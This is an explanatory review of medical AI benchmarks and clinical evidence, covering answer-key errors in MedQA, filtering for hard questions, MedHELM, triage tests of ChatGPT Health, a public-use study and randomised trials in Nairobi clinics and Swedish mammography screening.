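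Most of these 97 are probably not errors in the key. The team had picked the questions so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong, which favours both hard questions and faulty ones. Most of the clinicians worked in the UK, where some treatment guidelines differ from American ones. They could also read GPT-4's answer, which was usually wrong by the key and may have swayed them. After the first 149 questions, the team told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on this set. The share of questions on which neither clinician matched the key then fell from 37% to 25%.

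The clinicians also never saw the key, so the study can't distinguish their mistakes from mistakes in the key. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) used a better procedure for MedQA, in which raters first answered without the key, then saw it and decided whether they still disagreed.

### The 2026 audit of answer keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 612 questions, with their options and answer keys but without any model's answers, to Claude Opus 5.5. The model worked out its own answer to each question and then rated the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined all 136 complaints about the keys and upheld 125.

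| Questions | Audited | Flagged | Key wrong or outdated | Key correct, but another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 125 flagged questions are 4.1% of the 3,076, but the auditor judged the key wrong or outdated in only 25 (0.8% of the total). For another 37, it accepted the key but found a second answer equally good, and it rated the remaining 63 as ambiguous or flawed.

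Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Much of that rise was automatic, because every model had missed 65 of them, and removing those would raise the best model's score by 1.9 points even if their keys were correct. The ranking barely changed, though DeepSeek V4 Flash moved just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had been tied. Faulty keys therefore don't seem to distort comparisons between these models, at least across the four sets combined.

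The auditor was an AI, which may share the mistakes of the models it was checking, and no clinician has reviewed its verdicts. The audit also concentrated on questions that models got wrong or disagreed about, so it may have missed wrong keys that every model agreed with, because those questions look solved. It flagged none of the 60 solved questions in its sample, but with a sample that size, the true rate of flags among solved questions could still be as high as 5%.

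Software-generated answer keys can be much less accurate than those written for exams. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical scores from patient notes. An automated audit flagged 279 of its 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors, and physicians agreed in all seven of their reviews. The causes included misread notes and points added up by the wrong rule.

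### What a 3% error rate does to a score

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 30 of its 1,000 questions, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score 97%.

| Model | Matches on 970 sound questions | Matches on 30 faulty ones | Score | Medically correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect doctor | 970 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Model A | 950 | 0 | 95% | 98% |
| Model B | 920 | 30 | 95% | 92% |
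| Model C | 970 | 30 | 100% | 97% |

Model A gave the right answer on all 30 questions with wrong answer keys and lost the marks, while Model B gave the key's wrong answers and gained the marks. A score of 95% could therefore mean that a model was medically correct on anywhere from 92% to 98% of the questions.

To score 100%, a model must repeat every mistake in the answer key. It could do that by having learned the key in training, or by making the same errors as the people who wrote it. Model C scores higher than the perfect doctor on this benchmark even though it is wrong more often.

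If 3% of MedQA questions are faulty, a random sample of 660 would include about 20 of them. OpenEvidence's Darwin and the three general-purpose models each missed six or fewer of their 660, so either far fewer than 3% of those answer keys are wrong or the models had learned some of the wrong answers.

Questions with two equally good answers affect scores less. If they make up 3% of a benchmark and a model picks between the two answers at random, it loses about 1.5 points. That is still larger than the gaps between the leading models on MedQA, which are under one point.

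### Keeping only the hard questions

When most models score above 90%, one remedy is to keep only the questions they often get wrong. Shao and colleagues built MedicalAgentsBench this way. They ran a group of models on eight question sets, including MedQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, and kept the questions that fewer than half of the models got right. After further checks, 862 questions remained. GPT-4o scores 88.2% on all of MedQA but 32.2% on the 100 MedQA questions in MedicalAgentsBench.

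The filter did find questions that need more reasoning. Four medical students rated 180 questions by the number of steps needed to answer them, and the hard ones needed more steps. The students agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.62).

But the filter also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose the models mostly fail on 120 of the 1,000 questions in the example above. Good models tend to miss questions with a wrong key, so the 120 would include nearly all 30 of those. The share of faulty keys would rise from 3% to about 25%, and the perfect doctor's score would fall from 97% to about 75%. The 2026 audit found the same pattern. It flagged 61% of the questions that every model missed and 13% of those that divided the leading models.

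Shao and colleagues had the medical students look for invalid questions and removed 21. Five had wrong answers, five lacked necessary information and eleven were clinically irrelevant. That is a small share compared with the audit's 61%, although the audit used an AI reviewer and a stricter filter.

The filter also has the selection effect that pushed MedQA-MM scores below guessing. GPT-4o mini averages 11.0% on MedicalAgentsBench, where guessing would score roughly 20%. Newer models have an advantage because the questions were not chosen using their mistakes. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "hard" depends on the models they tested.

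A fairer hard set would need clinicians to check the answer key of every question left after filtering, and would use one group of models to choose the questions and report scores for a different group. Without those steps, a low score on a hard set is poor evidence that models lack medical knowledge.

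## What benchmark accuracy shows about clinical readiness

Clinical readiness means evidence that a system is safe and useful for a stated task, with real patients and real users. Before a model can do a patient any good, several things have to go right in turn:

1. The model answers a prepared question correctly, as on MedQA.
2. It is still right when it works from records, scans or questions that nobody has tidied up.
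3. A clinician or patient gets the right answer out of it and recognises it as right.
4. That person makes a better decision than they would have made alone.
5. The better decision improves the patient's health.

Almost all the scores on the nine sets concern only the first step. Researchers have now tested each of the other steps, with much more mixed results.

### Notes, records and paperwork

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, evaluates models on tasks drawn from everyday work in health care. The MedHELM team listed 121 tasks in five categories, which 29 clinicians reviewed, and assembled 37 benchmarks to cover those tasks. Twelve of the 13 benchmarks the team made from scratch use electronic health records. The team keeps 14 datasets private, partly so that no model can train on them.

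All nine of the tested models now have successors. The table gives the range of scores in each category, where 1 is the maximum.

| Category | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53 to 0.63 |

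The models did worst on tasks that exams don't cover, such as assigning billing codes to notes and writing database queries, and they also struggled to calculate medical values from patient notes. Good results on other benchmarks were a poor predictor of results on MedHELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash was in the 86th percentile on general rankings but in the 44th on MedHELM.

The category scores are only roughly comparable, because some benchmarks have fixed answers and others require free text, which a "jury" of three language models graded. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury agreed with the clinicians at 0.47, slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.43). But an automatic measure of wording similarity reached 0.44, so the jury added little. Doctors evidently disagree a good deal about what makes a good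 note or reply, and no grading method can remove that disagreement.

### Doctors' own questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. The model being tested writes the next reply, and another model grades it against criteria that physicians wrote. MedHELM's builders object that these criteria reward long, cautious replies. Such replies suit a chatbot that advises the public on its own better than one that assists a doctor, who can ask a follow-up question.

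The NYU Langone team that compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI used HealthBench as well as MedQA. The *Peer Review File* for that study, by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, shows that the first version relied on those two benchmarks alone. One reviewer made several objections:

- OpenAI had built HealthBench, the model that graded the answers, and GPT-5, one of the best-scoring models.
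- The general models could have seen both public benchmarks in training.
- The team typed questions into the clinical tools by hand in a browser but sent them to the general models through a programming interface, where hidden instructions and length limits may differ.
- Nobody had checked the answers for harmful advice, and no physician had rated them.

In response, the team replaced the single grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It also added a much better test, using 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's own GPT system during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

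| System | Mean physician rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. Gemini, OpenEvidence and UpToDate came in the same order on MedQA, which is the best evidence here that an exam score can predict something useful.

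Part of the gap concerns style, since OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity and the physicians did not flag significantly more harmful or invented content in any one system's answers than in the others'. The questions may also favour general chatbots, because clinicians chose to ask them to a GPT system. The reviewer accepted the physicians' ratings as the main evidence but wanted a breakdown of error types and a comparison of cost, speed and citation quality, which matters a lot for tools that doctors use to look things up. Another reviewer pointed to a different benchmark, NOHARM, on which a specialised medical model narrowly beat the best general one.

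### Real patients with imaging

For *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), an orthopaedic surgeon picked 32 cases from clinical practice, nearly all with X-rays or other scans. The correct answers were based on what turned out to be true of each patient, including findings at surgery. The team gave each case to seven AI systems through the systems' public websites and apps, using the highest reasoning settings. The surgeon graded the answers, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades.

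Only 47 of the 224 answers (21.0%) passed. Copilot and Sarvam 105B passed 8 cases each; Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Perplexity passed 7 each; and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek passed 5 each. These differences are far too small to rank the systems. All seven failed the same 11 cases, often by making the same mistake. On one hip X-ray, they all missed a second, less obvious fracture. Checking one system's answer against another's would therefore often have failed to reveal the error.

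A system can also choose the right answer after misreading the image. In one case, the team wrote a patient history that conflicted with the scan. All seven systems chose the correct option, but the graders failed three for misreading the image. Six cases appeared as both multiple-choice and free-text questions, and in 16 of the 42 comparisons a system passed one version and failed the other.

The 21% pass rate doesn't measure how often these systems would get patients in general wrong, because the team admitted a case only if it contained something likely to mislead a model, such as a hidden finding or an unusual implant. No doctors answered the questions for comparison, so it isn't known how hard the cases are for people. The surgeon who chose the cases and wrote the questions also did the first grading, and the team may sell evaluations on the 28 cases it has not released. These limits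 make the study weak evidence of how often current systems fail, though it is good evidence of how they fail on difficult images.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health advice directly to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could judge how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 60 short cases and made 16 versions of each, 960 in all, by varying details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

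It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It also told 65% of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. It was much more accurate on the cases in between, at 93% for those that could wait weeks and 77% for those that needed a doctor within two days. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this pattern.

The 52% error rate comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered four cases and only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, and including those would lower the rate to 17%. The true rate for all emergencies depends on the mix of conditions people bring, which the study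 did not try to reproduce.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test required a single-letter answer and banned clarifying questions. They gave six other models the same four emergency cases in several formats.

| Case written as | Answer format | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| The original structured prompt | One letter | 17% |
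| A message in a patient's own style | One letter | 21% |
| A message in a patient's own style | Free text | 50% |

The free-text answers scored worst, but every error was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to classify as "24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if further signs appeared. A four-letter scale can't show whether this advice is good or dangerously delays care, because that depends on the patient.

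The reply shows convincingly that the format affects the measured rate, but it is weaker as a defense of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test. They point out that in the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies in their basic version. But for the asthma case without test results, the basic version was the only one of 16 variations that ChatGPT Health got right. It is reasonable to conclude that it handled this kind of asthma attack badly and that its error rate on emergencies in general is still unknown.

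### When the public uses a model

Researchers wrote the messages in the triage test, whereas *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) had ordinary people write them. Its 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read descriptions of everyday medical situations and were asked what kind of care they needed and which conditions might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

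| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using models. The control group did about as well as the people using models at choosing the level of care.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with participants, compared with 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. At most about half of the participants who were given a relevant condition repeated it in their final answers. The models typically suggested two conditions, of which a third were right, and participants were hardly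 better than chance at choosing between them.

Models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then tested whether a benchmark would have predicted these results by scoring the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Conversations in which a language model played the patient weren't much better predictors. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

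The experiment was limited because participants were only imagining an illness, for a small payment, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap a little, because an answer counted as correct if any condition listed in it was right, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a model can have medical knowledge without its users benefiting from it.

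### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a health worker with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool runs GPT-4o in the background of the electronic patient record. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge the red pop-up but may ignore its advice.

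In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. They report 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

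At first the tool had little effect on diagnosis or treatment, because clinicians often left the red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached them, sped up the software and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the control group, where the software recorded alerts but did not display them.

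The result is encouraging, with some reservations. The physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can make a record look better without changing the care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. At follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

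A later randomised trial tested an updated version of the tool in the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

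| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the 16 clinics. The trial didn't show a benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

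In 2,000 records that physicians reviewed, clinicians with the tool again documented better decisions, with 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. It is uncertain why these decisions didn't lead to better patient outcomes. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. Clinicians also followed the tool's advice in full in only 19.5% of cases, although reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool during the earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began, and what they learned from it would shrink the difference between the groups.

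Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Some talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received its summary. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average instead of 4.4, and patients found communication easier. The specialists' notes showed no detectable change in diagnosis, tests or treatment, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that doctors will copy the chatbot. The trial did not measure patients' health. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, still describe the effects of such tools on decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain.

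### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence in this area comes from mammography software that can't answer MedQA questions. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which decided whether one radiologist or two would read it.

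The team randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the software and followed them for two years. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These tend to be aggressive, so a good screening programme should have few.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
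| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, a margin the team had fixed in advance. It met that aim, with a ratio of interval cancer rates of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the method also cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

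The sensitivity figures, combined with the 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the software led to about 76 more cancers found but only 11 fewer missed. Many of the extra cancers must be ones that would have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. Finding them early may save lives, but showing that will take longer, as the trial has not yet measured deaths.

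Accuracy would have been a useless measure here, as it is for rare findings on chest X-rays, because a programme that told every woman she was healthy would be right about 99.3% of the time, more often than the real programme.

The trial is more convincing than any of the language-model studies because it tested one defined task inside the normal service, with a comparison group and an outcome close to what patients care about. The model's answers also went to specialists who had a settled procedure for acting on them. But the trial is evidence only for that use of that software in a country with a well-organised screening programme.

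### What high and low scores are worth

Benchmarks are cheap, quick and repeatable, and a low score can rule a system out. In MedHELM, three small models scored between 19% and 41% on MedBullets, where guessing gets at least 20%, and below 10% on medical calculations. Those scores are enough to reject the models for either task without a trial. Rising scores have also accompanied real improvement. The physicians at NYU preferred the models with higher MedQA scores, and models that could barely beat a search engine on MedQA in 2020 could not have run a tool like AI Consult.

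A high benchmark score doesn't establish that a model is safe. Bean and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence of this. Part of a model's score may also come from the answer options, and Gu and colleagues found that models can answer image questions well without the image.

These positions are compatible because an ability can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate tools would be safe and useful in a clinic, and that all 20 score above 90% on a benchmark. If 60 of the other 80 also score above 90%, then only 20 of the 80 high-scoring tools, or 25%, are suitable, while every tool that scores below 90% is unsuitable. As more models pass 90%, a high score becomes less useful to a buyer.

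A low benchmark score can rule out a tool for clinical use only if the benchmark tests something the job requires. The mammography software, for example, does its job well with no exam knowledge.

### What accuracy leaves out

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that health chatbots for the public may need safety checks before release, as medical devices do. Some tools currently fall outside such rules. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so ethics committees and a safety board oversaw the trial. A regulator or a hospital buying a tool needs several kinds of evidence that an accuracy figure doesn't provide.

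**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A doctor can then use its confidence to decide which answers to double-check. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings, and 95.6% of them were "high". The chatbots failed to recognise 23 emergencies and rated their confidence "high" each time, so the ratings did not help identify the most dangerous mistakes.

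A safe system must sometimes decline to answer or ask for a better image, but standard accuracy counts either response as a wrong answer. A model that knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions will score 80% if it admits that it doesn't know the rest. If it guesses instead, it will score about 85% and give about 15 confident wrong answers. In the ClinEdge tests, no system expressed doubt or asked for a better image in any case it failed.

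Accuracy counts every wrong answer the same, however severe the error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives a fuller breakdown of 150 responses from each of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems.

| Recommended urgency | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 116 | 106 | 95 |
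| Different but acceptable | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Too urgent | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Not urgent enough | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| No clear recommendation | 2 | 3 | 6 |

ChatGPT-5.5 had higher exact accuracy than Grok 4.1 (77% to 63%). But half of ChatGPT-5.5's 34 mismatches were harmless, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged almost three times as many patients. The researchers rated 2 of ChatGPT-5.5's under-triage errors and 8 of Grok 4.1's as severe, too few for a firm comparison.

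An average can hide poor results for some groups of patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients. The data are compatible with anything from 8 points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of the eight Black patients and one of the eight white ones, a gap that chance alone would produce more than a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2.7 points would take roughly 2,800 independent cases in each group. Most of the nine benchmarks have fewer questions than that in total, and few of the nine record the patient's race.

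A benchmark score describes one version of a model on one day. Developers update their models, and ClinEdge's graders found that the same system sometimes gave a different answer to the same case on another date. Problems also arise in the software around the model. AI Consult became too slow to be useful as more people used it, which Penda's staff discovered only by sitting with clinicians. During the later trial, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the control group. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, reviewed reports of harm and could see what the tool would have advised the clinicians who didn't have it. A hospital needs such records to know whether a model is still working safely, and it can collect them only after the model is in use.
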